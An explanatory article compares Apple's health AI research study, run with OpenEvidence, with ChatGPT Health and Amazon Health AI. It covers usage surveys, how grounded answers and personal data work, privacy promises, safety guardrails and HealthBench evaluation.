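# Apple's health AI research study compared with ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI

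## Three ways to offer health answers from AI

A health assistant is a chatbot that answers consumers' health questions, such as what a lab result means, whether a symptom matters, or what to ask at the next appointment. In 2026, three large US technology companies each offered one to the American public. OpenAI and Amazon released theirs as products. Apple, which has not announced a product, offered its chatbot through a research study, the Apple Health AI Usage Study ("the Apple study"), which examines how participants use, understand and trust the chatbot's answers.

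OpenAI announced its assistant, ChatGPT Health, on 7 January. It opened a waitlist and said it planned to reach all users within weeks (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Also in January, Amazon gave its assistant, Amazon Health AI, to members of One Medical, the primary-care company it owns. On 10 March it began opening the assistant to US customers of its website and shopping app, who don't need to belong to One Medical or Prime, Amazon's subscription service (Niasse, *Amazon launches healthcare AI assistant on its website, app*, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* describes a waitlist for this release too, and The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) reported that reaching all of them would take some weeks more. OpenAI announced its wider release on 23 July, for US users aged 18 and over, in *Launching Health in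 ChatGPT* (2026). It now calls the assistant "Health in ChatGPT". Apple followed on 15 November with a study that will admit up to 200,000 people. It runs the study with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature.

### How many people already ask

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as working out the cause of a symptom or making sense of lab results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The same survey found that 51% of adults use chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about two in three chatbot users use them for health reasons.

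Other surveys found similar shares, though each asked a slightly different question. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in a poll of 24 February to 2 March that 32% of adults had sought advice from AI on their physical or mental health in the past year. A second KFF (2026) poll, from 7 to 31 May, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. That increase is the best evidence of growth, because KFF used the same measure both times. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey from October to December 2025 that found one in four adults used AI for health information. The rise from that figure to Pew's third of adults in June is weaker evidence, because some of it may come from differences in wording.

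Younger and better-off people are more likely to use AI for health questions. Kikuchi and colleagues put the share of users at 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over, and at 48% in upper-income families and 28% in lower-income ones. The age gap may be narrowing. In *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, NORC reports the biggest increases among adults 45 and over and among first-time users. Speed is the main attraction, but cost also matters. In KFF's March report, 19% of health users named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, as did 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000.

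Nearly all of Pew's health users call the information helpful, with 47% rating it extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the answers were right, because someone who receives a wrong answer in clear and confident English has no particular reason to rate it lower. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell true from false in chatbots' health information.

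### From question to answer

In a hypothetical example, a user notices that their resting heart rate has risen from 58 to 70 beats per minute in a month and asks a health assistant whether to worry.

A rise of 12 beats in a month is a real change for this person, even though 70 is well within the 60 to 100 that doctors usually give as the normal range for an adult at rest. The earlier reading of 58 was slightly below that range, as is often the case in fit people. Poor sleep, a few weeks without exercise, stress or a new medicine could explain the rise, but so could an infection, anaemia or an overactive thyroid. A good answer depends on facts that the user has not mentioned.

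A health assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well. They then train it further on conversations and on judgements of which replies are better. Developers also test the trained model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, for example, describes tests that use realistic health conversations and scoring guides that physicians wrote.

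Given only the user's one sentence, a model will probably state the normal range, list some common causes and suggest seeing a doctor if there are other symptoms. This may be good advice, but the model doesn't look anything up. What it learned about heart rates in training is spread across its parameters, and it produces false sentences by the same calculation as true ones, with the same fluency. If the user asks for a source, a model working from training alone can give a reference that looks right but doesn't exist.

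A grounded answer is one attempt at a remedy. Before the model writes anything, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model works from. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. The Apple study takes this approach. Apple says that participants will see links to peer-reviewed clinical sources with each response, and it names *The New England Journal of Medicine* among the publications OpenEvidence draws on. ChatGPT can do something similar when it searches the web, so assistants differ partly in which documents they search and how consistently they do so.

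Citations let readers check an answer, and they let the company bring in new research without retraining the model. They do not guarantee that the answer is right. The search can miss the most relevant paper. The model can overstate what a passage says, or apply a finding about heart patients in their seventies to a healthy 30-year-old runner. A link to a medical journal helps only users who open it and can understand the article.

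### What personal data adds

The other way to improve the answer is to give the model more information about the person. With the user's permission, software fetches some of their health data and adds it to the prompt, leaving the model's settings unchanged. For the heart-rate question, this could be 30 daily readings, the hours slept each night, and a note that the user started a new prescription on day 12. The reply can then include not only general causes of a raised heart rate but also the fact that this user's began to climb on day 13. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a participant who asks how to improve their resting heart rate gets advice based on their own measurements.

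OpenAI describes answers that use a person's connected data as "grounded in your own information", which is easy to confuse with grounding in documents. Medical literature describes people in general, while a health record describes one person. An assistant may have either or both. It could cite five sound papers on resting heart rate and miss the decongestant the user has been taking all month, or it could quote every reading correctly and draw a conclusion that no study supports.

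On an iPhone, apps read a user's health data through Apple's HealthKit system, with the user's permission. The user sees the same data in the Health app, which is why OpenAI refers to connecting "Apple Health". Most of the data is timestamped measurements from the phone, a watch or another app, such as heart rate, steps, workouts and sleep. Apple says participants in its study can choose to share data including resting heart rate, activity, sleep and lab results.

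An electronic medical record is the file a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient, with diagnoses, prescriptions, allergies, test results and clinicians' notes from visits. It overlaps little with HealthKit, mainly in lab results, and the two kinds of data have different weaknesses. HealthKit may have a reading for every night of the month, which would show whether the rate crept up or jumped, but it offers hardly any interpretation, and a new watch or a looser strap can shift the numbers. A medical record may have only one entry for the whole year, but that entry could be a thyroid test with a doctor's opinion.

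Records can also be out of date. OpenAI warns users that a medicine may stay on the list after they have stopped taking it. Suppose the user who asked about their heart rate stopped taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, three weeks ago. That alone could explain the rise. If the record still lists the drug as current, the model has reason to look for another cause, and its answer may be worse than if it had seen no record and had asked about medicines.

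Many people have already given AI such data without waiting for a dedicated service. In KFF's March report, 41% of those who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, said they had entered personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of these, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information, compared with 77% of the public. Kikuchi and colleagues reported that 29% of chatbot health users were extremely or very comfortable sharing such information and 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, with most of the rest in between.

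### "Should I worry?"

The user is in effect asking for triage, a decision about how urgently a person needs care and from whom. The answer could be to do nothing, to mention the problem at the next check-up, to ring the surgery this week or to go to an emergency department now. A nurse on a telephone line would decide by asking about chest pain, fainting, breathlessness and fever. A health assistant has to ask the same questions or rely on the user to volunteer the information.

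An AI health answer can raise a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary visit, some expense and a night of worry. It can also give false reassurance, which can do much more harm and is harder to detect, because a person who decides to stay home doesn't appear in any clinic's records.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In KFF's March poll, 16% had done so for physical health in the past year. Of those who had used AI for advice on physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or another provider, and about four in ten did not. Many of their questions were probably trivial, such as how long a cold lasts, but the poll doesn't distinguish those cases from ones in which the person should have seen a clinician.

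### A study and a product

All three assistants can take the heart-rate question, but OpenAI and Amazon are serving customers they want to keep, while Apple is recruiting people who consent to take part in research. Apple's study asks what drives trust, how good the responses are, whether people understand them and what they do afterwards. ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026) observes that tests of medical AI often focus on accuracy, while much of this study's focus is on the person who receives the answer, who may misread an accurate answer or take it as firmer than the evidence allows.

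Apple's stated reason for this approach is that a dedicated study is "the most thoughtful way to understand" how people engage with health AI, according to Sumbul Desai, its vice president of Health and Fitness.

The two categories overlap, because companies routinely learn from their customers without having to call it a study. OpenAI first gave access to a limited group, found that more than 70% of their health-related conversations took place outside the separate space it had built for such conversations, and changed the design before the July release. At Amazon, Andrew Diamond, the chief medical officer of One Medical, told Fierce Healthcare that the company evaluates every interaction, mostly by automated means, and passes a fraction to human clinicians.

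Participants in Apple's study get real answers from a working chatbot. Someone who asks the heart-rate question may act on the reply that evening, long before Apple has analysed any survey responses. Apple acknowledges that such health tools may give incomplete or unclear responses, and cites this as a reason for the research. It also states that its app is not meant to diagnose or treat any condition. OpenAI says much the same of ChatGPT Health, and The Next Web reports that Amazon does not intend its assistant for diagnosis or treatment unless a care provider is involved. If an overactive thyroid is causing the faster pulse and the chatbot replies that there is nothing to worry about, a study participant faces the same delay in treatment as a customer would.

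## How the Apple study works

Apple announced the study at HLTH, a health-industry conference in Las Vegas (Pifer Parduhn, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*, 2026). Apple calls the study "virtual". Participants download an app, enrol through it and complete the rest of the study on their own phones.

### Joining

Participants must be at least 21 and live in the United States. They also need iOS 26 or later on an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that supports Apple's built-in AI features (Apple Intelligence). Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) lists the iPhone 15 as the minimum, but the ordinary iPhone 15 doesn't support Apple Intelligence.

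The phone requirement is slightly puzzling because the app reportedly doesn't use Siri or Apple Intelligence. Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026) attributes this detail to The Verge. Apple's announcement doesn't explain the requirement. Inquisitr also reports that the iPhone processes each question and removes identifying details before OpenEvidence receives it. This may be the reason for the requirement, because finding a name or address in free-form text is a task for a language model, and phones that support Apple Intelligence can run a small one.

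The requirement excludes Android users and people with older iPhones. Better-off Americans already use chatbots for health questions more than others do, and limiting the study to recent, fairly expensive phones will probably over-represent them further. The study can enroll up to 200,000 people but could end up with far fewer.

Before enrolling, people give informed consent after the app explains what taking part involves. The app also asks for details such as age and education. Apple will need these to find out whether, for example, a 70-year-old who left school at 16 understands the same answer as well as a 30-year-old graduate.

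### Asking about a heart rate

Suppose the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70 in a month joins the study. They can pick a suggested health question, type their own or dictate one through the iPhone's keyboard. Apple's pictures of the app, in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026), show a screen of suggested questions, a summary of personal health metrics and a list of medical sources.

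If the user shares no health data, the app would probably give much the same general answer as any other chatbot, but with links to its source articles. Apple uses plain language so that users don't have to read the articles, but this also means that many will trust the links without checking them.

If the user shares HealthKit data, the app might point out that their sleep hardly changed during the month, but that they stopped running in the week the rise began. If the shared lab results included a recent thyroid test, the app could use that too.

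The app might still miss the cause. Apple's examples of data that participants can share don't include medicines, so the app may not know that the user began a new prescription on day 12 unless it asks or the user mentions it. Apple describes the app as conversational, which suggests that users can add such facts in a later message, but Apple hasn't said how readily the app asks for them.

After reading the answer, users can rate it on criteria that include accuracy and relevance, and can add comments. They can judge relevance well because they know whether the answer dealt with their own situation. But a convincing wrong answer can score well on accuracy, just as it can on helpfulness in Pew's survey. To measure correctness, Apple would need clinicians to review a sample of answers, and it mentions no such review in its announcement.

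Participants then receive surveys during the study, monthly according to Technopolis News and occasionally according to ABC News. Technopolis News also reports that the study will run for more than 12 months, while AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026) calls it a year-long project. If every place were filled and every participant answered a monthly survey, the study would collect 2.4 million responses in a year. The real number will be lower because people tend to drop out of app-based studies.

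Surveys can capture health outcomes that users don't yet know about when they rate an answer minutes after reading it. A user may think an answer is excellent in December, then report in February that their pulse stayed high and that they finally saw a doctor, who found an overactive thyroid. If the February survey covers these events and not only satisfaction, Apple will learn that a highly rated answer led to a two-month delay.

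### Preparing for the doctor

Apple also wants to know whether health AI can help participants prepare for appointments. The heart-rate user, for example, might bring a short note with the date the rise began, the readings before and after it, current medicines and two or three questions. In a 15-minute appointment, a doctor could learn more from that note than from a patient who remembers only that the watch "has been showing higher numbers lately".

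Preparation can also go wrong. ICT&health points out that patients may now arrive with detailed explanations or recommendations from systems outside the healthcare organisation, and that nobody yet knows enough about whether this improves understanding or adds uncertainty. A patient convinced that a thyroid problem is causing their symptoms may not think to mention that they take a decongestant. The doctor then has to address the patient's theory before getting to the facts.

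Apple's Sumbul Desai told ABC News that people with clear, medically grounded information can arrive at appointments "feeling more prepared, informed, and confident". That may well be true, but participants can reliably report only whether they feel prepared, not whether they are. Apple doesn't mention asking their doctors, who could say whether the visits went better.

### What Apple wants to learn

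Apple says the study's findings on trust, response quality, comprehension and everyday health actions will inform the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry". In the same announcement, Desai says the findings will help Apple "continue building trusted tools", without saying what those tools might be. Pifer Parduhn notes that Apple could use the findings in product development.

Trust is the hardest of the four to interpret, because a designer who knows what makes people trust an answer can use that knowledge to help them recognise good answers or to make every answer more persuasive. John Brownstein, a Harvard professor and ABC News contributor, said researchers need to know whether people trust answers "appropriately", which means trusting the right answers and doubting the wrong ones. To measure that, Apple would have to know which answers were wrong, so the study of trust depends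 on the study of quality.

Comprehension is easier to test, as long as Apple asks people to use what they have read. Almost everyone will say yes if asked whether they understood an answer. Asking the heart-rate user which symptoms should send them to an emergency department would show whether they understood the warning. Apple's announcement doesn't include the survey questions.

Apple wants to see how sharing HealthKit data affects how relevant answers are and how well people understand them. But participants choose whether to share, and those who do may be more interested in technology, more worried about their health or more trusting. If they rate their answers higher, those traits may be the reason rather than the data.

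### OpenEvidence's part

Landi (2026) writes in *HLTH26* that OpenEvidence supplies the underlying clinical AI. Apple designed the research app around it. ABC News reports that OpenEvidence normally writes for professionals, so Apple uses its own technology to turn the material into easily understood answers.

People need an NPI, the number that identifies a US healthcare provider, to use OpenEvidence's normal service, according to the company's App Store description, which AppFollow's *OpenEvidence* reproduces. In marketing text on Spark by MWM's *OpenEvidence*, the company claims that 40% of US physicians use the service. With about a million practising physicians in the country, that would be some 400,000 people, in line with the "hundreds of thousands" of verified professionals in the App Store description. Both figures are the company's own, and wide use among doctors is only indirect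 evidence of accuracy, since they may like a tool because it is fast and free.

The same marketing text lists *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) and more than 300 journals as sources. It also advertises a partnership with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres that writes treatment guidelines. In 2025, OpenEvidence signed content agreements with the publishers of the two named journals, which give it the full text of their articles. Without such an agreement, software can often read only the abstract, a summary of a few hundred words. An abstract might report that a higher resting heart rate goes with a higher risk of heart disease, while the full paper might show that most participants were over 60 and that the risk rose only above 80 beats per minute. Both details would matter to a healthy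 30-year-old with a resting heart rate of 70.

ABC News says OpenEvidence is "trained on" medical journals. Apple says OpenEvidence generates answers "using" information from them. Apple's description fits better with the linked citations, because a model can't reliably name its sources from training alone.

Systems that base their answers on a library of articles usually prepare the library in advance. Software cuts each article into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the closest passages. It can therefore match a question about a heart "going faster than it used to" with a paper on "elevated resting heart rate", although the two phrases share only one word. A second model often ranks the closest passages before the language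 model uses them to write its answer.

The passage that most closely matches a question isn't always the best evidence. A study of 40 cyclists that matches the question almost word for word may rank above a review of 40 trials that uses more general language. Developers can adjust the ranking to favour guidelines, large reviews and recent work, and the quality of a grounded answer depends largely on how well they do this. Readers who see only the final answer and its links can't tell which sources the search left out.

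OpenEvidence is free for clinicians and has made its money mainly from advertising aimed at them. In its announcement, Apple does not mention advertising in the study app or any payment between the two companies.

### Tests of OpenEvidence

Researchers outside the company have tested OpenEvidence, with mixed results. *The Use of an Artificial Intelligence Platform OpenEvidence to Augment Clinical Decision-Making for Primary Care Physicians* (Hurt et al., 2025) describes a test in which physicians rated its answers on five patient cases. They rated the answers highly for clarity and relevance, but the answers mostly supported plans the treating doctors had already made. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the system is wrong.

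Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They gave 1,000 test items to two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and a rival, and to three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general-purpose models did better, including on completeness, communication and attention to context. This counts against the idea that a specialised medical system must be the safer choice, although all the systems tested date from 2025 and their developers may have changed them since.

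Neither result applies directly to the Apple study, because both teams tested the answers OpenEvidence gives professionals, while Apple's participants read a version rewritten by Apple's technology. Apple is trying to improve communication, so the rewriting could correct one of the weaknesses that Vishwanath and colleagues found.

Rewriting OpenEvidence's text in plain language could also introduce new errors. Suppose OpenEvidence writes that a medicine "has been associated with modest increases in resting heart rate in some patients". "This medicine can raise your heart rate" would be a fair paraphrase, but "your medicine is raising your heart rate" is a diagnosis and could lead the user to stop taking it. Both versions would cite the same reputable source. To find where an error arose, Apple will need to compare OpenEvidence's original text with the version the participant saw.

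In Apple's announcement, Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues for the partnership. He says patients and clinicians use AI tools "built and tested in separate worlds", and expects them to have better conversations when both use versions of the same trustworthy tools. If the heart-rate user's doctor also uses OpenEvidence, the two may well start from the same articles, and the doctor may have less to correct.

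A doctor who checks a patient's answer in a related system is not getting an independent second opinion. If OpenEvidence's search misses an important paper for the patient, it may miss it for the doctor too, and the agreement between the two answers will make the mistake seem more credible. Wachter asks for rigorous study as well as connection, and this risk would be worth studying. Apple doesn't say whether Wachter has a role in the research.

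### Where the data goes

Apple says in its announcement that study data will not be used to train AI models. It also says that participants decide whether to share HealthKit metrics and survey responses, and that it has security measures for the study data it maintains.

According to Inquisitr, Apple says that the iPhone removes identifying details from each question before OpenEvidence receives it, and that OpenEvidence deletes the question and response within 24 hours. Technopolis News also reports the 24-hour limit and says that Apple anonymises the data before it reaches an unnamed "secure third-party cloud provider". Apple's announcement includes neither the time limit nor the anonymisation, so for now both claims rest on journalists' accounts of what Apple told them.

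Identifying details can be hard to remove. Suppose a user writes: "I'm Anna Kowalski, the only midwife in my town, and my pulse has gone from 58 to 70 since Dr Lee changed my tablets." Software can easily remove the two names, but a neighbour may still recognise Anna from her job and the size of her town. Removing every such clue would sometimes remove medically relevant facts too. A midwife's night shifts, for example, could help explain a faster pulse.

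Apple also doesn't explain in its announcement what happens to HealthKit readings when a participant shares them. If OpenEvidence's model writes the personalised answer, it must receive the readings in some form along with the question. The readings could stay on the phone if OpenEvidence supplies only general medical information and Apple's software personalises it there. This would expose less data, but the clinical AI would not receive the readings on which the advice depends.

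Inquisitr, citing Unite.AI, reports that according to the app's App Store privacy label, the app may collect identifiers and link them to the user's identity, for analytics and to make the app work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about anonymisation. Apple has to know which ratings and surveys belong to the same participant to follow them through the year, and it can keep that link while sending OpenEvidence questions with no name attached. But the label suggests that questions could still be connected to the participant who asked them, which someone told that the data is "anonymised" could easily assume is impossible.

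The 24-hour limit applies to OpenEvidence. Apple must keep at least some data for much longer to carry out the research, but it gives no retention period in its announcement.

The promise about training also leaves Apple free to use the study to improve a chatbot in other ways, such as changing the written instructions that its model receives with every question. If participants understood short answers better, Apple could instruct a future assistant to write short answers, which would be consistent with its stated aim of using the study to inform design.

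### When a question is worrying

Apple says that the app has guardrails "intended to detect certain concerning questions" and suggest, if needed, that the participant follow up with a provider or other resources. Apple doesn't list the questions. It promises only a suggestion to follow up, while Technopolis News says that the app will direct users to specific providers when a question concerns a medical issue.

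The original heart-rate question would probably not trigger a guardrail, and probably shouldn't. If the user added "and I fainted on the stairs this morning", the app should stop discussing sleep and exercise and tell them to get medical help.

Many dangerous cases are less clear than that. The user might mention the pulse in one message, feeling "a bit breathless" three messages later, and a long flight last week in passing. Each remark is mild, but together they could suggest a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A guardrail that checks each message separately would miss it. One that reacts to every mention of breathlessness would send so many people to hospital unnecessarily that users would learn to ignore it. The warning sign might also appear only in the shared data. Apple mentions only detecting "questions" and doesn't say whether the guardrail checks HealthKit readings.

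Inquisitr reports that the study provides no live medical monitoring, so a participant who describes chest pain shouldn't expect a clinician to read the message and call back.

In a footnote to its announcement, Apple says that the app does not replace the advice of medical professionals, and that participants should consult a doctor or clinician about health concerns or to "verify medical information". This is sensible advice, but some people turn to chatbots because they can't afford to see a doctor, and they are unlikely to follow it.

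### What Apple has made public about the research

Apple's announcement is a press release, and it leaves out much of what another researcher would want to know before judging the study.

| Detail | Apple's announcement | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | No name | |
| Lead investigator | No name | |
| Trial registration | No number | |
| Comparison group | No mention | |
| Length | No mention | More than 12 months (Technopolis News); a year (AppleInsider) |
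| Publication | No journal or date | Apple plans to make findings broadly available (Inquisitr) |

An ethics board may still have reviewed the study, even though Apple hasn't named one. Apple requires approval from an independent ethics review board for health research on people in any app built with ResearchKit, its software for running studies on the iPhone. Apple didn't say in the announcement whether the new app uses ResearchKit, but it would be surprising if the company had held its own study to a lower standard. Naming the board would let participants and other researchers know whom to ask about the review.

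In a registration, researchers publicly state what they plan to measure, ideally before they begin. This makes it harder to collect 50 measurements and later present only the five that came out well. Apple has provided such details before. TrialX's *apple health study* lists the 2025 Apple Health Study under the registration number NCT06958523, and Cult of Mac named its principal investigator, the cardiologist Calum MacRae, when the study opened.

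The comparison group matters most for what the study can prove. Apple could show citations to only half the participants, then compare how well each half spotted weak answers. An app makes this kind of random assignment easy, and with tens of thousands of people even small differences would show up. Apple may be planning such a comparison, but it has described only what participants can do in the app and what it hopes to learn from them.

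Making the results "broadly available" could mean publishing a journal article with full methods and data tables, or posting a few pages on Apple's website. Apple didn't commit to either in its announcement, or to publishing results that reflect badly on the chatbot.

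## How ChatGPT Health works

ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT. Since January, OpenAI has turned it into a set of health data that ChatGPT can use in any conversation.

### From a separate space to every conversation

In the January version, users opened Health from ChatGPT's sidebar to ask questions. ChatGPT kept these conversations and their associated files and apps separate from everything else. Health also had its own memory, the facts about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT could still use information from ordinary chats in Health, but nothing from Health would reach the ordinary chats. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might use a recent move the user had mentioned in an ordinary chat to improve a health answer.

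OpenAI opened its waitlist to people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI gave no reason for the exclusion, but it may be because these places have strict laws on health data. Users elsewhere could connect Apple Health and several consumer apps, such as MyFitnessPal for food logs and Peloton for workouts. Only users in the United States could connect medical records.

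The wider release took more than six months instead of the few weeks OpenAI had planned, and it covered only the United States. The same four plans include the feature, so it is free to use. OpenAI dropped the separate space because early users mostly asked their health questions elsewhere in ChatGPT. Health is still in the sidebar, but as a dashboard for managing connections, browsing records and looking at trends. Early users' old chats are in a folder called a Health Project, which still has its own memory.

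| | January | 23 July | Since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Separate space | Any ChatGPT conversation | No change |
| Devices | Web and iOS | Web and iOS | Also Android, the desktop app and Dots |
| Memory | Separate | Shared with other chats | No change |
| Permission to use connected data | Automatic when relevant | ChatGPT asks first by default | Automatic by default for new connections |
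| Training on conversations that use the data | No | No | Depends on the user's settings |

OpenAI changed the permission default on 14 September, and on 28 September it began letting users select a chart or record for an explanation, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Android version appeared in the notes of 19 November. This version reads data from Health Connect, Google's counterpart to HealthKit. The same update brought health data to Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which can use it for reminders and suggestions.

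### Connecting the data

Suppose the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70 has an iPhone and a free ChatGPT account. They could ask their question without connecting any health data and get a general answer. For an answer based on their own data, they would open Health in ChatGPT, choose Apple Health and select which data to share, such as heart rate and sleep.

Next, users search for their clinic or hospital, sign in to its patient portal and consent to sharing their records. The company b.well then fetches the records for OpenAI. It can do this because the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients the right to move their electronic records into other companies' apps, as Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* explains.

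The b.well network covers more than 2.2 million providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources, according to the company's announcement, *OpenAI selects b.well to power secure health data connectivity*, in AI Spectrum India. It uses FHIR, a standard format for health records. In FHIR, a prescription has labelled fields for details such as the drug, dose and date, so an app doesn't need different software for every hospital. Some providers are still missing, but users can ask OpenAI to add theirs.

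Users can also connect Function Health, which sells laboratory tests, and Amazon's One Medical. Most of the other apps offered in January are no longer listed as direct connections. MyFitnessPal, for example, now sends its data through Apple Health or Health Connect.

The first transfer can take a few minutes, or longer for someone with a long medical history. ChatGPT then shows the user their conditions, medicines and family history to check. Someone who stopped taking a beta-blocker three weeks ago can mark it as no longer current, which removes one likely cause of a bad answer. This corrects only the profile in ChatGPT, so the hospital's own list stays wrong until someone there changes it.

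### Asking about the heart rate

The user can now type the question into any chat, but ChatGPT sometimes fails to detect that it calls for health data. Adding "@Health" to the message makes ChatGPT more likely to use the data, according to OpenAI's help article *Health in ChatGPT*.

In July, ChatGPT would have asked for permission at this point, and the user could have allowed access once or always. New connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins, the tools and accounts connected to ChatGPT. Unless the user has changed that setting, ChatGPT reads the health data without asking. It still applies extra checks, and may ask the user to confirm, before sensitive actions such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's reason for the change was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to stop the prompts. New users who want to be asked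 each time now have to find the setting.

OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT selects the relevant records. ChatGPT probably looks up a few kinds of data, such as a month of heart-rate readings, recent sleep and current medicines. It might then answer that the user's heart rate began rising the day after they started a new prescription.

The Apple study's app could miss this connection if the prescription didn't come up in the conversation. The timing could also be a coincidence, for example if the user caught a virus the same week. A careful reply would suggest asking the pharmacist or prescribing doctor. Unlike Apple, OpenAI doesn't promise links to medical literature with every answer, so a user may have less to check the reply against.

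ChatGPT can also send an unprompted update when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the user's readings, so the user might hear about the faster pulse before noticing it. This would be valuable if their thyroid were overactive, but if they had only loosened their watch strap, it would be a false alarm about something that hadn't worried them.

### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT conversations in storage and in transit, and adds further encryption for connected health data. This protects the data from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the traffic, but OpenAI's systems have to decrypt it to answer a question. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) says that a limited number of authorised staff and service providers might access health data to improve the safety of its models, unless the user has opted out. It also says that OpenAI doesn't sell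 personal data, but may share it with contractors and disclose it to comply with the law or as part of a business transaction.

ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations about those records. If a user mentions worrying about their heart, ChatGPT may remember this and suggest gentler walks when they plan a holiday in another chat. In January, the separate memory would have prevented this. Users who want the old separation can create a project with its own memory, use a temporary chat or turn memory off.

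When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes that source's synced data within 30 days. Any readings that ChatGPT quoted in an answer stay in the conversation until the user deletes it. To remove everything about their heart rate, a user has to disconnect Apple Health, delete the conversation and check their saved memories.

OpenAI has also weakened its promise about training. At the July release, OpenAI said it would not use connected data, or conversations that draw on it, to train its foundation models or target ads, whatever the user's training setting. An earlier version of its help article included the same promise. That version must date from 28 September or later, because it describes the chart explanations released that day.

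The current version makes the promise only for the synced data itself. Conversations that refer to the data, and anything derived from it, now follow the user's general setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which OpenAI tells users to turn off if they object. So OpenAI won't train its models on the synced heart-rate readings, but if the setting is on, it may use an answer that says the user's pulse rose from 58 to 70 after they started a new medicine. The promise about ads no longer mentions conversations either, though OpenAI doesn't say that it uses them for ads.

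OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October don't mention this change, and its privacy notice of 29 June still says that by default OpenAI doesn't use such conversations to improve its models. People rely partly on these promises when deciding whether to connect their records. *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, published by OpenAI's partner b.well, says consumers must be able to understand how an app will use their data before they connect it. Someone who connected their records in July, relying on the announcement, has reason to check the setting now.

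### How OpenAI developed and tested it

OpenAI says it worked over two years with more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They gave feedback on model answers more than 600,000 times. Their feedback influenced how ChatGPT words its answers, including how strongly it urges people to see a clinician.

OpenAI also worked with physicians to create HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The model being tested writes the best reply it can to the user's last message. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria, such as facts the reply should include or jargon it should avoid. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for things a reply shouldn't do. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench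 benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

Here is how two replies to the heart-rate question might score on an invented list of criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 8 | Yes | No |
| Asks about new or stopped medicines | 7 | No | Yes |
| Explains that 70 is in the normal range | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States that the user has thyroid disease | −6 | No | No |
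| **Score** | **20 possible** | **13/20 = 65%** | **12/20 = 60%** |

If Reply A also told the user that they had thyroid disease, it would lose 6 points and fall to 35%.

Reply B doesn't mention chest pain or fainting, yet it scores almost as well as Reply A. An average over thousands of conversations can hide many such omissions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a research survey, makes a similar criticism, reporting that models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than their averages and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. The survey covered 2025 models, and OpenAI says its later ones have improved at both.

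Scores have risen quickly. In a 2025 chart, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for its GPT-4o model and 59.8% for its later o3 model. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 scored 31.6%.

OpenAI has since added a harder test, HealthBench Professional. It chose the examples from 15,079 candidates, favouring those that were difficult for its recent models, according to the abstract on Wizwand. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make a model fail. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on this test, and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a separate product for professionals. Physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and internet access (The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* lists a score of 60.5, adjusted for answer length, for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that paying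 users had at the July release.

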